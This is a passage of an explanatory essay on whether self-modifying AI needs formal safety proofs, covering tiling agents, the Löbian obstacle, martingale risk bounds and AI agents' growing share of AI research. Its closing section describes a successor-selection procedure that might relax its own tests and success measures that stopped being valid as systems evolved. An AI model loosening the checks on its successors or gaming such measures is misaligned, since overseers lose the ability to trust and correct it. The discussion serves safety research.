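Many AI researchers have a different doubt, which is that no useful AI will rely on proofs to rewrite itself. Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student in machine learning, raised it in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its self-modifications safe, or that it could. He pointed out that AI systems already modify themselves whenever they learn, without anyone requiring proofs. He wasn't highly confident in his view, and thought it reasonable for MIRI to try its own approach while others tried theirs.

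Yudkowsky replied with his usual concern that independent risks add up over a billion successive changes. In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein says that keeping the risk of each rewrite below one in 100 billion would be enough for a 99 percent chance of success over that many rewrites. Fallenstein knows of no way to become that confident about a claim such as "this design won't destroy the world" except a machine-checked formal proof.

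Steinhardt would have started with a martingale, a tool from probability theory. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures the AI's quality, and a catastrophe happens exactly when the number reaches 0, where it then stays. Suppose also that no rewrite lowers the number on average. An AI that starts at 0.99 then has at least a 99 percent chance of never reaching 0, however often it rewrites itself. This is because the average stays at 0.99 or above, and since the number never exceeds 1, its average can't exceed the probability that it is still above 0.

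So a long series of uncertain steps can be safe overall. But someone still has to show that each rewrite meets the condition on averages, and Fallenstein thought the idea restated the problem more than it solved it. In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein granted that the idea allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but said most steps would still require extreme confidence. Steinhardt answered that a good restatement is useful. This one suggests, for instance, that an AI should take a risk only if it expects to learn something that reduces later risks.

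The risk from each rewrite could also shrink over time. If the first rewrite carries a risk of 1 in 100, the next 1 in 1,000, and so on, the total stays below 2 percent. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) builds a theory on this observation, using a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The gate's chances of accepting a harmful change must have a finite sum, and its chances of accepting a good one must have an infinite sum. Without the second condition, a gate could qualify by rejecting every change, which would prevent any improvement.

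The AI's chance of survival depends heavily on how fast the risk declines. If the risk at the nth rewrite is 1/(n + 1), as in the earlier example about logical induction, the AI almost certainly fails eventually, but if the risk is 1/(n + 1)², it has a 50 percent chance of surviving forever. A proof from true axioms would easily meet the first condition, but the condition doesn't require proof, so Steinhardt was right to that extent.

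### Why more testing may not help

It is harder to see how anyone could know that the risks were so small. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 discussion, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said that he trusted them within the conditions they cover. If a thousand draws from a barrel all succeed, he is happy to rely on the next draw from the same barrel. But he argued that an AI that has become far more capable is no longer drawing from the same barrel, and that each self-modification could be a critical failure.

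Amodei asked where rigour has to begin. He imagined a vision system that nobody understands in detail, and saw no reason why an AI containing it couldn't learn the vision system's limits and use it safely. Yudkowsky largely agreed about vision. He wanted rigour mainly in the parts of a system that decide on its self-modifications, because an error there can permanently change the system's goals. Their views were therefore closer than the word "proof" suggests.

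Steinhardt also argued that an AI can choose successors that are easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every possible move between groups, and verify this simplified model by computer. Program analysts do this successfully with complicated software. Fallenstein accepted that such methods could work for the next version, but was thinking of the millionth, which a much smarter version will design on principles that nobody yet understands. The first AI can only reason that each version will check the next one properly, and Löb's theorem obstructs this reasoning.

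Steinhardt wasn't persuaded by the case for studying Löb's theorem. He found it very abstract, and the concrete examples he knew from AI and program verification counted against it. Fallenstein couldn't give an example of a realistic AI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe a realistic AI of that kind.

In the interview with MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, argues that people are not a counterexample, even though they change how they think without formal proofs, because they hardly modify themselves. He says his brain used the same learning algorithm throughout his move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism. Fallenstein adds that a person who safely made a long series of deep changes to themselves would probably have used machine-checked proofs.

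Events since 2013 have tested only one half of Steinhardt's doubt, whether proofs are practical. Muehlhauser objected in the same interview that formal verification scales badly, and Fallenstein expected future AI to take over the tedious work. Claude has since written proofs about 123 software libraries, which supports Fallenstein's expectation. But those proofs concern ordinary code, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody has stated precisely what it would mean for them to be safe. Whether proofs are needed remains untested, because no AI has yet rewritten itself often or deeply enough.

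### What the authors claim for their result

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't think the difficulty will block AI, and they say any such limit would apply equally to humans. In a comment on the post announcing their draft, Yudkowsky explained that they had invented a simple formal agent to give themselves a precise difficulty to work on, not as a design for a real AI. He also conceded that the people who eventually build a safe self-modifying AI might get past the problem as a side effect of doing something else.

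He did insist that the problem was not limited to proofs. Standard decision theory has no good account of an agent that reasons about its own reasoning, and the Löbian obstacle is a case where one can show exactly what goes wrong. Another participant gave an example that involves no rewriting of code, in which an agent is offered $10 to destroy itself. To refuse, the agent has to believe that its future decisions will do more good than the $10.

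A similar dispute arose in the comments on Demski's call for collaborators. The commenter who preferred research with a fixed meta level asked whether the Löbian obstacle was so central. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling, because probabilistic results look strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove that each of its actions is safe. But he was less optimistic than the commenter about fixing the meta level, because if nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

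### How AI now helps to build AI

AI systems already do a good deal of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures their contribution at the company. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they completed 79 percent of tasks, but completed only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

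OpenAI counts agent use, lines of code changed and experiments run, among other things, none of which involves a formal proof about a successor. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company also says humans are still central to AI development. As long as people decide which new model to train and release, no AI has to justify its trust in the next one. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines don't need human approval for each version, but they rely on test scores rather than proofs.

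The old question returns when an AI can also revise the procedure that chooses its successors. A new version of that procedure might relax the tests or allow changes that the old one excluded, so guarantees about the old version don't automatically apply to the new one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this point and cites experiments in which automatic measures of success stopped being valid as the systems they measured evolved. It also discusses tiling agents, and treats it as an open question how any such guarantee could last through a long series of updates to systems built on language models.
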